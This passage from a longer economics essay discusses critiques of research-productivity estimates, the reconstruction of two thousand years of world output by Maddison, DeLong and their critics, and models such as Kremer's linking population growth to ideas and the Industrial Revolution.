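Dividing research spending by wages is meant to correct for talent as well as inflation. If a field expands by hiring less able people, they should earn less and so count as less than one effective researcher each. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that nobody has shown that pay tracks research ability this closely. Salaries may vary much less than talent. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. Graduate pay would then understate how much the cost of equally good researchers has risen.

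Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with graduate wages growing one percentage point faster a year, and again with GDP per person in place of wages. The β for the whole economy fell to 2.5 in the first case and 2.6 in the second, while the β for chips stayed at 0.2 in both. Counting researchers in all the rich OECD countries, instead of American spending, produces a similar or larger fall in research productivity. A 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund, cited on the blog Nintil, extended the finding beyond the United States.

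Guzey and colleagues show how a chain of assumptions could eliminate the 18-fold increase in chip research. Weighting each company's budget by its semiconductor patents, as Bloom and colleagues do in one version, reduces the increase to eightfold. If half of that work now goes into solar cells, sensors and other products, the increase falls to fourfold. If the typical chip researcher has also fallen from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%, and is therefore a quarter as productive, the increase disappears. Guzey and colleagues present this as a test of the result's robustness, and they think it implausible that the effort needed stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone really believes that no more research of constant quality went into Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975.

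The first of these corrections has the best support, but it changes the overall result little. An eightfold increase over 43 years would put β for chips at 0.14, which is still low and above zero.

### Measuring ideas

Guzey and colleagues also argue that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises A by a constant percentage, and by that definition research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

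These two results describe the same history. When β is between 0 and 1, absolute gains get easier while percentage gains get harder, so a β of 0.2 implies both an 18-fold fall on the percentage measure and a rise of tens of thousands on the absolute measure. The percentage measure is the relevant one for growth models because living standards have grown by a roughly constant percentage. Bloom and colleagues make this point in their reply, and add that if crop yields or TFP have grown along a straight line, as Guzey and colleagues maintain, then exponential growth is even harder to sustain.

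The objection is stronger against the medical studies, where Bloom and colleagues measured years of life saved because life expectancy has risen in a nearly straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing units in which past progress looks steady ensured that any rise in research effort would appear as a fall in research productivity. The medical results are therefore hard to compare with the others.

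TFP is also a poor measure of ideas because it can fall while technology improves. Between 1973 and 1982, American TFP fell by about 2%, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Guzey and colleagues add that free services such as Wikipedia add little to GDP, and can lower it when they replace something people used to buy.

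These errors could change β considerably, but they are unlikely to bring it to zero. For research productivity to have stayed constant while effort rose 23-fold, the true growth of ideas would also have had to rise 23-fold, for example from 1% a year to 23%. More plausibly, ideas might have grown by a steady 3% a year, about twice the measured rate, which would make β 1.4. β could also be higher than estimated, because some TFP growth came from a better allocation of workers and capital, and removing it would leave slower growth of ideas.

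Studies of individual products cannot settle whether ideas are getting harder to find in general, because new fields may replace exhausted ones. A study of vacuum tubes, for example, would have missed the transistor. Figures for the whole economy include new fields, and research productivity has still fallen. Bloom and colleagues concede that this decline could be misleading if the number of people creating entirely new products stayed constant while all the growth in research went into improving existing ones. They consider this unlikely in a growing population, but they have no direct count of how many people do each kind of work.

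### When research effort jumps

Nearly all these estimates come from periods in which research effort grew fairly smoothly. Such data let us estimate the ratio of λ to β much better than either number alone, so Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work and λ is 0.5, a β of 0.1 fits the record for chips just as well.

The difference matters when effort changes suddenly. If research effort grows by 10% a year in two fields, one with λ and β both equal to 1 and the other with both equal to 0.3, each field improves by 10% a year and their histories look identical. If research effort then jumped tenfold and stayed there, growth would rise to 100% a year in the first field but only 20% in the second. Both technologies would eventually be ten times better than they would have been without the jump, but the second field would take much longer to get there.

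Cunningham and colleagues likewise do not expect their ratio to hold if AI pushes research off its steady path. They propose that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers about doubling only the staff would give a rough estimate of λ for researchers alone, which matters most in the first months after a large increase in AI labour.

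## How two thousand years of output were estimated

Bloom and colleagues' data on research productivity begin in the 1930s, when growth had already reached its modern pace. To study how growth reached that pace, economists need estimates of output for centuries when no government measured it. They get these by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of output per person, both of which involve a lot of guesswork before about 1820.

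Most estimates in use today build on the work of Angus Maddison, a British economist who died in 2010. He started from 1990, a year for which he had good price comparisons between countries, and worked backwards using each country's growth rates. If a country had $10,000 of income per person in 1990 and had grown by 2% a year for a century, its income per person in 1890 would have been about $1,380. Economic historians had reconstructed growth rates back into the nineteenth century for many countries, but Maddison had much less evidence for earlier periods.

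Maddison took many of his early population figures from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For income, he assigned his subsistence level of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, to places he thought were near that minimum. Elise Brezis, reviewing the OECD Development Centre's 2001 edition of his work, notes that he assumed incomes of about $400 in the Americas and the area of the former Soviet Union for the whole first millennium. He also assumed, she notes, that income per person in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden grew by 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1820.

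Where he could, Maddison looked for signs that farmers were producing more than they needed to eat, such as the growth of towns. In the year 1000, Europe had four towns with more than 10,000 people, but by 1800 such towns held 10.6% of Western Europe's population. In China the share rose only from 3% to 3.8%. Maddison took this as support for his view that European incomes had pulled ahead.

The table shows his world totals from *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, in 1990 international dollars. Each growth rate is the annual average since the date in the row above.

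| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | GWP (billions) | Growth of income per person | Growth of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | $445 | $103 | – | – |
| 1000 | 268 | $436 | $117 | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| 1500 | 438 | $566 | $248 | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $667 | $695 | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 1870 | 1,272 | $875 | $1,113 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1913 | 1,791 | $1,525 | $2,732 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
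| 1950 | 2,524 | $2,111 | $5,330 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1973 | 3,916 | $4,091 | $16,024 | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 2001 | 6,149 | $6,049 | $37,194 | 1.4% | 3.1% |

The series ends in 2001. Its successor database continues to 2022 but uses 2011 dollars, so adding its latest figure as another row would mix two sets of prices.

### How a small error changes the growth rate

In Maddison's figures, world population grew from 231 million in year 1 to 268 million in 1000, or 0.015% a year. The economist Michael Kremer used figures of 170 million and 265 million, which give a rate about three times as high, 0.044% a year. The rates differ mainly because the estimates for year 1 are 61 million apart, while those for 1000 are nearly the same.

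The growth rate is sensitive to errors in the starting population because the total change over the millennium was small. If Maddison's population for year 1 is 16% too low, there was no growth, and if it is 16% too high, the true rate was more than double his estimate.

Errors of this size are possible. The U.S. Census Bureau's table *Historical Estimates of World Population* collects published estimates, which range from 1,550 million to 1,762 million for 1900 but from 170 million to 400 million for year 1. Several of the estimates for year 1 are around 300 million, which would mean that population fell slightly over the next thousand years if Kremer's figure for 1000 is right. Estimates also differ for shorter periods. Jean-Noël Biraben estimated that population fell from 256 million to 206 million between the years 200 and 400, while McEvedy and Jones put it at a steady 190 million.

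Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence than it looks. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found that authors usually make small changes to earlier estimates, so very few sets of estimates are independent. Kremer, Maddison and the widely used Dutch database HYDE all draw on McEvedy and Jones, who relied heavily on work from the 1940s. For the period before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones based their estimate partly on how densely gorillas live today. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, concludes that their figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries.

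### DeLong's extension to one million BCE

The economist Brad DeLong (1998) extended the record back to one million BCE. He used Kremer's population figures and, because almost none of that period has income data, inferred income from population growth.

DeLong reasoned that people with plenty of food have large families. European settlers in the Americas roughly doubled their numbers every generation, but the world's population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. Most people must therefore have lived close to subsistence. This argument comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that population grows until it uses up any surplus. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014), which reprints the paper, DeLong cheerfully describes the procedure as a way to "make data up out of thin air".

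To estimate incomes before 1820, he compared world population growth with Maddison's income estimates from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed the same relationship held earlier, and so estimated income at about $340 per person when the population was barely growing, and about $117 more when it grew by 0.1% a year.

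| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | GWP (billions) | Growth of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | $340 | $0.04 | – |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $344 | $1.4 | 0.0004% |
| 1 | 170 | $404 | $69 | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 265 | $494 | $131 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | $512 | $218 | 0.10% |
| 1800 | 900 | $722 | $650 | 0.37% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $1,263 | $2,052 | 1.2% |
| 1950 | 2,516 | $2,138 | $5,379 | 1.9% |
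| 2000 | 6,272 | $6,103 | $38,282 | 4.0% |

These figures are also in 1990 dollars, and those for 2000 are projections. DeLong preferred another version, which multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, and called the adjustment "somewhat arbitrary". The adjustment lowers income per person in year 1 to $109. Newberry considers the version in the table the most accurate available for world income per person, partly because Maddison's successors provide no clear way to combine their regional figures into a world total.

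DeLong calculated early incomes from population growth, so his series can't serve as independent evidence that the two rose together. His formula also doesn't distinguish poverty from other causes of stalled population growth, such as disease or war. In Kremer's figures, population stayed at 360 million between 1200 and 1300, so DeLong's estimate of income fell to $331 in 1300, below its level in one million BCE.

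### Clark's charge that the early figures are fictions

In a review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy 1-2030 AD*, the economic historian Gregory Clark calls the numbers before 1820 "fictions". He objects above all to the $400 minimum. Of Maddison's 27 income estimates for the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. By 1820, when better data begin, nearly every society was richer than that, so the growth in between follows from the assumed minimum. Maddison's world average for 1820 is only $667, and Clark points out that with a minimum of $700 the estimates would show no growth from year 1 to 1820.

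Clark also argues that $400 is implausibly low. It would buy about three quarters of a kilogram of bread per person a day, or 1,500 calories, with nothing left for clothes or shelter. The surviving groups of hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators that anthropologists have studied eat a median of 2,340 calories a day, including some from meat, which costs far more per calorie than bread.

His most direct evidence is wages. He assumes that 40% of people work, for 300 days a year, and that wages make up 70% of income. An unskilled worker in a society with an income of $400 per person would then earn the equivalent of about 1.55 kg of bread a day. English labourers earned the equivalent of 7 kg a day in 1209 and 9 kg in the 1440s.

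Maddison had already answered an earlier version of this argument, which was based on the wages of builders in southern England. Those wages fell by 60% relative to prices between 1500 and 1800. He replied that builders were only about 5% of the workforce in 1700. Another 56% worked in farming, and many of them ate what they grew, so rising food prices did them little harm. The wage records also did not show how many days anyone worked. The historian Jan de Vries studied lists of the possessions people left at death in England, the Netherlands and colonial America. These lists suggest that living standards rose, since almost every generation from the mid-seventeenth century to the late eighteenth left more and better goods than the last.

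Clark's estimate depends heavily on the number of days worked per year. His conversion implies an English income of about $2,300 per person in the 1440s, well above the $1,706 that Maddison estimated for Britain in 1820. Either income fell over almost four centuries, or the conversion overstates income. If labourers worked only 150 days a year, the estimate drops to about $1,160, which is still much higher than the $714 Maddison gave for Britain in 1500. Clark's evidence therefore shows that Maddison's early English figures were too low. It is much weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because Britain had less than 1% of the world's people in 1500.

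Clark and DeLong also use the heights of skeletons, since well-fed children grow taller. Clark reports that European men averaged 169 cm in the Mesolithic and Neolithic periods, slightly more than English men around 1820, and that the median in societies from the year 1000 and earlier was 166 cm. DeLong puts men in farming societies before industrialisation at only about 160 cm, and infers severe poverty. They disagree about how poor people were, but neither finds a clear rise in heights between the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. This counts against the slow rise in income that Maddison describes between 1000 and 1820.

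Maddison's defenders, according to the magazine Asterisk, argue that publishing a number forces scholars to state their assumptions, which others can then correct. They do not claim that his early numbers are accurate. In 2015, for example, new estimates for Britain by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues replaced Maddison's. Brezis was less sure that corrections would be enough, worrying that a first guess could influence every later estimate. She proposed instead that groups of specialists agree on the figures for each period.

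Asterisk traces all of the current database's estimates for year 1 to a 2009 paper by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen. They had a single wheat price for Roman Egypt from the mid-first to the mid-second century, and wages from three sources spread over 250 years. They estimated that the average inhabitant of the Roman Empire consumed the equivalent of 680 kg of wheat a year. The calculation converts wheat to dollars by valuing subsistence, set at 390 kg, at Maddison's $400, which gives about $700 per person in 1990 dollars. If subsistence were valued at $700, as in Clark's example, the same wheat would be worth about $1,220.

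### What the 2023 release changed

Researchers at the University of Groningen now maintain Maddison's work as the Maddison Project Database. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) presents its 2023 release, which covers 169 countries.

One set of changes concerns the price comparisons on which the method is based. Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Rebasing 'Maddison'* that Maddison's practice of projecting incomes back from a single modern year had drawn growing criticism. The new release keeps his 1990 comparison for earlier years, uses one from 2011 for the recent past, and adds a historical comparison of Britain and the United States. With this last addition, American income catches up with British income in about 1880 instead of the early twentieth century.

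For any given income today, faster past growth means a poorer starting point. Combining the 2011 comparison with China's official growth rates put the country's income between 1890 and the early 1950s well below subsistence. The new release uses Harry Wu's lower growth estimates, which raise China's income in the 1950s to a believable level.

The release also has close to 2,800 data points for the years before 1820, compared with 158 in Maddison's original. Part of the increase comes from giving figures every year instead of every fifty years, so it overstates how much more is known. According to the researchers' description of their sources, reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, only a few places left tax records good enough for a direct estimate, including England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. Much of the other work estimates income indirectly, from wages,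 food demand and the share of people living in towns. Maddison refused to use wages as a guide to national income, but much of the early data in his successors' database now depends on them.

The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that the world economy had pockets of growth before 1820 but began to accelerate only afterwards. Income per person rose nearly 14-fold (1,271%) between 1820 and 2020, or about 1.3% a year. This timing fits income per person better than total output. In Maddison's table, the growth rate of total output had already doubled after 1500 as population grew faster.

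The new release has no regional estimates for the years before 1820, which leaves the world total before then unsettled. Our World in Data publishes a 2,000-year series of world output that combines World Bank data from 1990 onward, the new release's growth rates from 1820 to 1990, and Maddison's own growth rates for everything earlier. The series is in 2021 dollars, but its first 1,800 years still depend on Maddison's assumptions.

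### Which features are robust

The rise after 1800 does not depend on the disputed assumptions. In Maddison's figures, world output grew 53-fold between 1820 and 2001, or 2.2% a year. If output in 1820 was twice his estimate, growth from 1820 to 2001 would fall to 1.8% a year and growth from 1500 to 1820 would rise to 0.5%, but the later rate would still be more than three times the earlier one. The OECD's *How Was Life?* reports a tenfold rise in income per person between 1820 and 2010, similar to the estimates from Maddison and Groningen.

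If anything, these figures understate the rise, because they value past and present output at fixed prices and so miss most improvements in quality. William Nordhaus calculated that an average worker in 1800 had to work 5.4 hours to buy the amount of light that less than half a second of work could buy in 1992. Standard figures show American real wages rising by about 1,400% over that period. Nordhaus estimated that the increase was between 4,000% and 19,000% after allowing for better goods.

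The faster growth between 1500 and 1820 is less certain. Maddison's and DeLong's estimates both show it, and it comes mainly from population growth, for which records improved over those centuries. But their population figures share sources, and the small rise in income per person could disappear if a different subsistence level were assumed.

The estimated trend in output between years 1 and 1500 depends on which data series is used. Average growth over the whole period is similar, at 0.06% a year in Maddison's series and 0.08% in DeLong's, but the timing differs. Growth was nearly twelve times as fast after the year 1000 as before it in Maddison's series, but only about one and a half times as fast in DeLong's. The evidence is too poor to choose between them, which is a serious problem for anyone fitting a curve to all two thousand years. Growth may have sped up gradually over many centuries,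 or it may have stayed very low until shortly before the Industrial Revolution.

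## Why growth sped up for centuries and then levelled off

The leading explanation of the long acceleration is a feedback loop between people and ideas. More people came up with more ideas, better ideas let the same land feed more people, and both grew faster. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Economists have built several versions of this account, but some historians attribute the Industrial Revolution to quite different causes.

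### Why better farming did not make people richer

The first half of the loop comes from Malthus. His model assumes that land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. It also assumes that population grows when income is above subsistence level and shrinks when it is below.

Suppose land earns a third of all income, and a better plough raises productivity by 10%. Incomes rise by 10%, more children survive, and the population grows. Each extra person leaves less land for everyone else, and by the time the population and total output are both 33% larger, income per person is back where it started.

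If the Malthusian account is right, technically advanced places should have been densely populated rather than rich. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, found that pattern across countries before industrialization. In Ireland, a later example, the potato allowed the population to grow greatly in the century before the Great Famine, with no improvement in living standards.

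England after the Black Death shows the mechanism in reverse. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) reports that between 1410 and 1510 the population was about a third below its trend and real wages were more than 50% above their normal level. Wages then fell as the population recovered, and by the late eighteenth century they were about where they had been in 1264. The model predicts these directions but a much smaller rise in wages, only about 14% for the loss of a third of the population if land's share of income is a third. Either land mattered more than that, or the surviving wage records exaggerate the rise in incomes.

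### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) added the second half of the loop. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The argument has six steps. In these steps, P is population, θ is land's share of income, and the amount of land is set to 1.

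1. Output depends on ideas and people: Y = A · P^(1−θ).
2. Dividing by P gives income per person: Y ÷ P = A · P^(−θ).
3. Population adjusts until income equals the subsistence level, m. So A · P^(−θ) = m, which means P = (A ÷ m)^(1/θ).
4. Since m never changes, population growth is a fixed multiple of the growth of ideas: growth of P = growth of A ÷ θ.
5. Everyone is a potential inventor, so research effort S is simply P. With λ = 1 and β = 0, the idea production function becomes: growth of A = δ · P.
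6. Putting step 5 into step 4 gives: growth of P = (δ ÷ θ) · P.

The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, so a world with twice as many people grows twice as fast. This is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. Income per person stays at m throughout, so total output grows at the same rate as the population.

The equation is easiest to solve by looking at land per person, 1 ÷ P. Write c for δ ÷ θ. The population gains c · P² people a year, which reduces land per person by exactly c every year, however large the population has become. Land per person therefore falls along a straight line:

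1 ÷ P = 1 ÷ P₀ − c · t

or, turned the other way up,

P = P₀ ÷ (1 − c · P₀ · t)

where P₀ is the starting population and t is the number of years since. A falling straight line must reach zero, and when land per person reaches zero the population is infinite. This happens after 1 ÷ (c · P₀) years, or one divided by the starting growth rate. At 2% a year, that is 50 years.

In 1960, when world population was growing by about 2% a year, three electrical engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a similar curve to the historical record. They announced, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

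Kremer argues that the relevant population is that of the whole area in contact, because ideas cross borders, even if slowly. He is answering the common objection that populous countries such as China and India were not the most inventive in modern times.

### How fast ideas may get harder to find

The derivation assumed that ideas never get harder to find. Restoring λ and β changes the result to

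growth of P = constant × P^(λ − θβ)

Growth still accelerates, and reaches infinity at a finite date, if λ is greater than θ × β. If the two are equal, population grows at a constant rate. The β of about 3 measured for the modern American economy falls on this boundary when λ is 1 and land's share, θ, is a third, so the loop would have produced no acceleration.

Kremer considered a third a generous estimate of land's share. If the share is 0.1, the exponent is 0.7 and growth accelerates strongly. Ideas may also have been easier to find in the past. Kremer's estimates from the historical record put the exponent between 0.9 and 1.4. He combined an exponent of 1 with modern growth rates to get a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. That β is probably too low, because he attributed 2% productivity growth to 1% population growth, although the number of researchers was growing much faster than the population.

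### The test on the population record

Kremer compared population growth rates in 37 periods, from one million BCE to the 1980s, with the population at the start of each period. Growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts, and accounts for 92% of the variation. Dropping the data from before 200 BCE barely changes the slope, and three other sets of population estimates give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

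These results are hard to reconcile with a constant rate of technological improvement, which would have made population grow at a constant rate too. But the model fits some long periods poorly. Starting from 170 million people in year 1, the fitted slope implies growth of 0.09% a year and an infinite population by about 1120. Actual growth averaged less than 0.03% a year over the six centuries after year 1. Kremer attributes the largest shortfalls to disasters, including the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the wars of the seventeenth century.

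The evidence for acceleration before industry also depends on an uncertain estimate of the population in year 1. In the same data, population growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to year 1 and 0.073% from then to 1600, so the rate roughly doubled well before the steam engine. If the population in year 1 was 300 million, as several historians estimate, the two rates become 0.043% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. That leaves one increase around the start of farming and another after 1600, which two separate breakthroughs could explain as well as a continuous feedback loop.

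Another possibility is that existing ideas led to new ones regardless of population size. If the growth rate of A rose with the cube of A (λ = 0 and β = −3), population would follow the same hyperbolic path. Kremer rules this out for recent times, because productivity has roughly doubled since the Second World War and would therefore now be growing eight times as fast. He concedes that the population record alone cannot rule it out for earlier centuries, so he also compared regions that had no contact with each other.

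### The test on regions cut off by the sea

When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between Asia and the Americas and between Australia and Tasmania. For more than 11,000 years, people in these regions could hardly learn from one another. If each region began with similar technology and the same population density, the largest region had the most potential inventors and should have advanced furthest.

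The ranking of regions by technology in 1500 fits this pattern. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and calendars. Next came Australia, whose people lived by hunting and gathering, and then Tasmania, whose people lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

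Kremer also used the equation to predict each region's population density. He chose the value of c that makes the prediction match the Old World's actual density and applied it to the other regions, with every region starting at 0.031 people per square kilometre.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by choice of c) |
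| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are close to the estimates, mainly because the model predicts almost no growth in such small populations. For the Americas, the prediction is less than a sixth of the estimated density. The test also requires a value of c more than six times the one from the world population record. Using a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region would raise the American prediction to about 0.2.

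If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would have finished in this order by chance only one time in 24. But four regions is a small sample, and larger land masses have more species of plants and animals as well as more inventors. Those extra species could have made it easier to start farming, and Jared Diamond uses this kind of advantage to explain why some regions took up farming earlier. Comparing land areas alone can't separate this advantage from the effect of population.

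### How the demographic transition ended the acceleration

Kremer's simplest model lets population adjust instantly, but people can have only so many children. If land's share of income is a third, productivity growth of 1% a year would require population growth of 3% a year to keep income per person from rising. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, income per person has to rise.

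Higher incomes at first led people to have more children but eventually led them to have fewer, a change called the demographic transition. In England and Wales, annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Over a similar period, schooling rose from 5.2 years for people born in the early 1850s to 9.1 for those born around 1900. Economists have suggested several reasons for the fall in births, including the greater value of education and the rise in women's wages, which meant that time spent raising children cost more in lost pay.

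After 1820, a larger share of Western Europe's output growth went to raising income per person, and a smaller share to supporting a larger population. Galor and Weil (1997) report in *Population, Technology, and Growth* that total output grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1820, with population growing about two thirds as fast as output in both periods. Population growth was 40% as large as output growth from 1820 to 1870, and only 20% as large from 1929 to 1990.

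After the transition, higher output no longer led to more births, and so no longer increased the number of potential inventors. More researchers still produced more ideas, and more ideas still raised output. Population growth now depended on how many children people wanted, and the growth of ideas tended towards the rate in the semi-endogenous formula, λ × growth of S ÷ β.

This explanation also works only if β is above zero, since otherwise even a slowly growing population would keep raising the growth rate of A. Growth takes time to settle at the new rate because the stock of ideas is still adjusting to the earlier increase in population. World income per person grew fastest in the 1960s, at 3.1% a year, and slowed to 2.1% in the 1970s and 1.3% in the 1980s.

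The demographic transition explains why growth stopped accelerating better than it explains why growth then stayed so steady. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, argues that theory has a simple explanation for accelerating growth but none as simple for two centuries of nearly constant growth in the leading economies. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, with no matching fall in the growth of income per person. In the semi-endogenous account, a rising share of people working in research offset the slower population growth, but the account does not require the offset to be so exact.

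### Whether the Industrial Revolution was inevitable

Ronald Lee published an earlier version of the loop in 1988. In his model, each doubling of the population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology, whereas in Kremer's model each doubling of the population doubles that rate. Roodman explains that Lee's economy can grow faster and faster but never reaches infinity. So a growth rate that keeps rising in the historical record is not, by itself, evidence of a hyperbolic curve.

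*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999, final version 2001) simulates the loop from 25,000 BCE onwards. People in the model choose how much to work and how many children to have, and death rates fall as they get richer. Left to run on its own, the simulated economy barely grows for thousands of years, then takes off at roughly the time the real economy did. It takes off only if λ ÷ β exceeds land's share, the same condition as for acceleration in Kremer's model. Otherwise technology and population keep growing forever but living standards do not.

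The basic simulation produces too many people, so Jones added two adjustments to match the population record exactly. One is a temporary loss of productivity in bad times, such as the fourteenth century. The other is the share of output that goes to inventors, which he interprets as a measure of property rights. In the adjusted simulation, people in the twentieth century found about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year as people did before 10,000 BCE. That increase is the product of three factors:

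- 108 from the larger population
- 4 from the help that old ideas give to new ones
- 245 from the larger share of output paid to inventors.

Without the improvement in inventors' pay in the twentieth century, the take-off would have come more than 300 years later. Jones concludes that, at least for the parameters he used, an industrial revolution was inevitable, but not the particular one that happened when it did. He calculated the factor of 245 by assuming a share of 5% for the twentieth century and working out the earlier shares from population growth, not from records of patents or prizes. The figure therefore includes anything else that made people more inventive, such as science, schools or cheaper books.

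Galor and Weil (2000) explain the take-off in growth and the later fall in births as results of a single process, in which education is central. When technology barely changes, children can learn all they need by watching their parents, and schooling has little value. As the population slowly grows, technology changes faster, until parents find it worthwhile to educate their children. Educated children speed up technology further, which makes education still more valuable. At first, rising incomes let families have more children and also educate them better. Later, the return to education rises so far that parents choose to have fewer children and give each one more schooling.

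Galor (2025), in *Unified Growth Theory*, compares this to water in a kettle, which heats steadily for a long time and then suddenly boils. He adds a second loop, in which families who invested more in each child had more surviving descendants, so the habit spread and made societies more inventive. His evidence includes the genealogies of nearly half a million descendants of settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800, where founders with a moderate number of children had the most descendants after four generations. This shows that investing in children could lead to more descendants in a frontier society with plenty of land, but not that such families made technology advance faster. Galor also argues that institutions, culture and geography strongly influenced when each country's growth took off, and he does not regard progress as inevitable.

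*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) reaches the firmest conclusion, that the take-off was bound to happen as long as productivity kept growing. In its model, an economy can produce the same goods on farms, which need land, or in factories, which do not. The model takes the rates of productivity growth in both as given, so population has no effect on ideas. At first factories are unprofitable and the economy is Malthusian. Once factories are productive enough to be profitable, people and machines move into them, land stops limiting income, and living standards rise. Consistent with this account, the value of American farmland fell from 88% of annual GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

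The model makes the shift to factories inevitable largely by assuming that factory productivity improves for thousands of years before anyone builds a factory. It also makes population grow at a constant rate throughout the farming era. If population growth sped up between the start of farming and 1600, the population loop can explain it but this model cannot.

### Institutions, science and coal as rival causes

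The main alternative is that a change in north-western Europe, above all in Britain, moved growth to a new level. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, emphasises science. According to *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations* (Galor, 2026), Mokyr holds that inventions were isolated events until the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment brought together people who understood nature and people who made things. Theory then improved techniques and was itself improved by work on practical problems. Skilled craftsmen turned designs into working machines, and British institutions kept established trades from blocking the machines.

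Other historians stress energy, or property rights that let inventors profit from their work. E. A. Wrigley argued that before coal, land limited the energy supply because nearly all heat and power came from wood, crops and animals. Coal removed that limit. Cheap land overseas may have helped in a similar way by supplying Europe with grain and taking in its migrants while its population was still growing quickly.

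The location of the take-off is the strongest point in favour of these accounts. In 1800 China had about 330 million people and Europe 180 million. A theory based on the number of potential inventors may explain why growth sped up somewhere in the connected world, but not why it did so in Britain rather than China. Galor objects that earlier inventions raised incomes only briefly because population growth absorbed the gains, and that lasting growth therefore needed a fall in births.

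British figures support part of this objection. In the data Hansen and Prescott use, output per hour rose about 2.6-fold between 1780 and 1870, while the population almost tripled. Fertility in England and Wales did not peak until 1871. Faster technological progress therefore raised British living standards for decades before births began to fall, so the fall in births did not start modern growth, although it may have been necessary to sustain it.

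Better evidence on inventions could help distinguish between the explanations. In the simplest population account, the number of important inventions per person stays roughly constant across centuries. A one-off change in science or institutions should raise that number sharply, starting in the places that changed. If coal was decisive, the jump should be concentrated in techniques that use a lot of energy and much weaker in fields such as printing or clockmaking.

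The two kinds of cause may also have worked together. In Jones's simulation, a larger population and a larger share of output paid to inventors contribute almost equally to the growth in idea production up to the period 1500–1900. A better institution or a new scientific method is worth more when many people can use it. A feedback loop between people and ideas could have made a take-off more likely with every century, while local conditions determined where and when it happened.

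## Statistical models of long-run growth and what they project

If growth sped up because the world kept getting larger, a curve fitted to the past should capture the speed-up, and extending the curve should show where it leads. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot tried this with population in 1960. They took 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years and obtained

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

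where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that later writers often round it, as *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) notes. The formula is then the same hyperbola as in Kremer's model, and population doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

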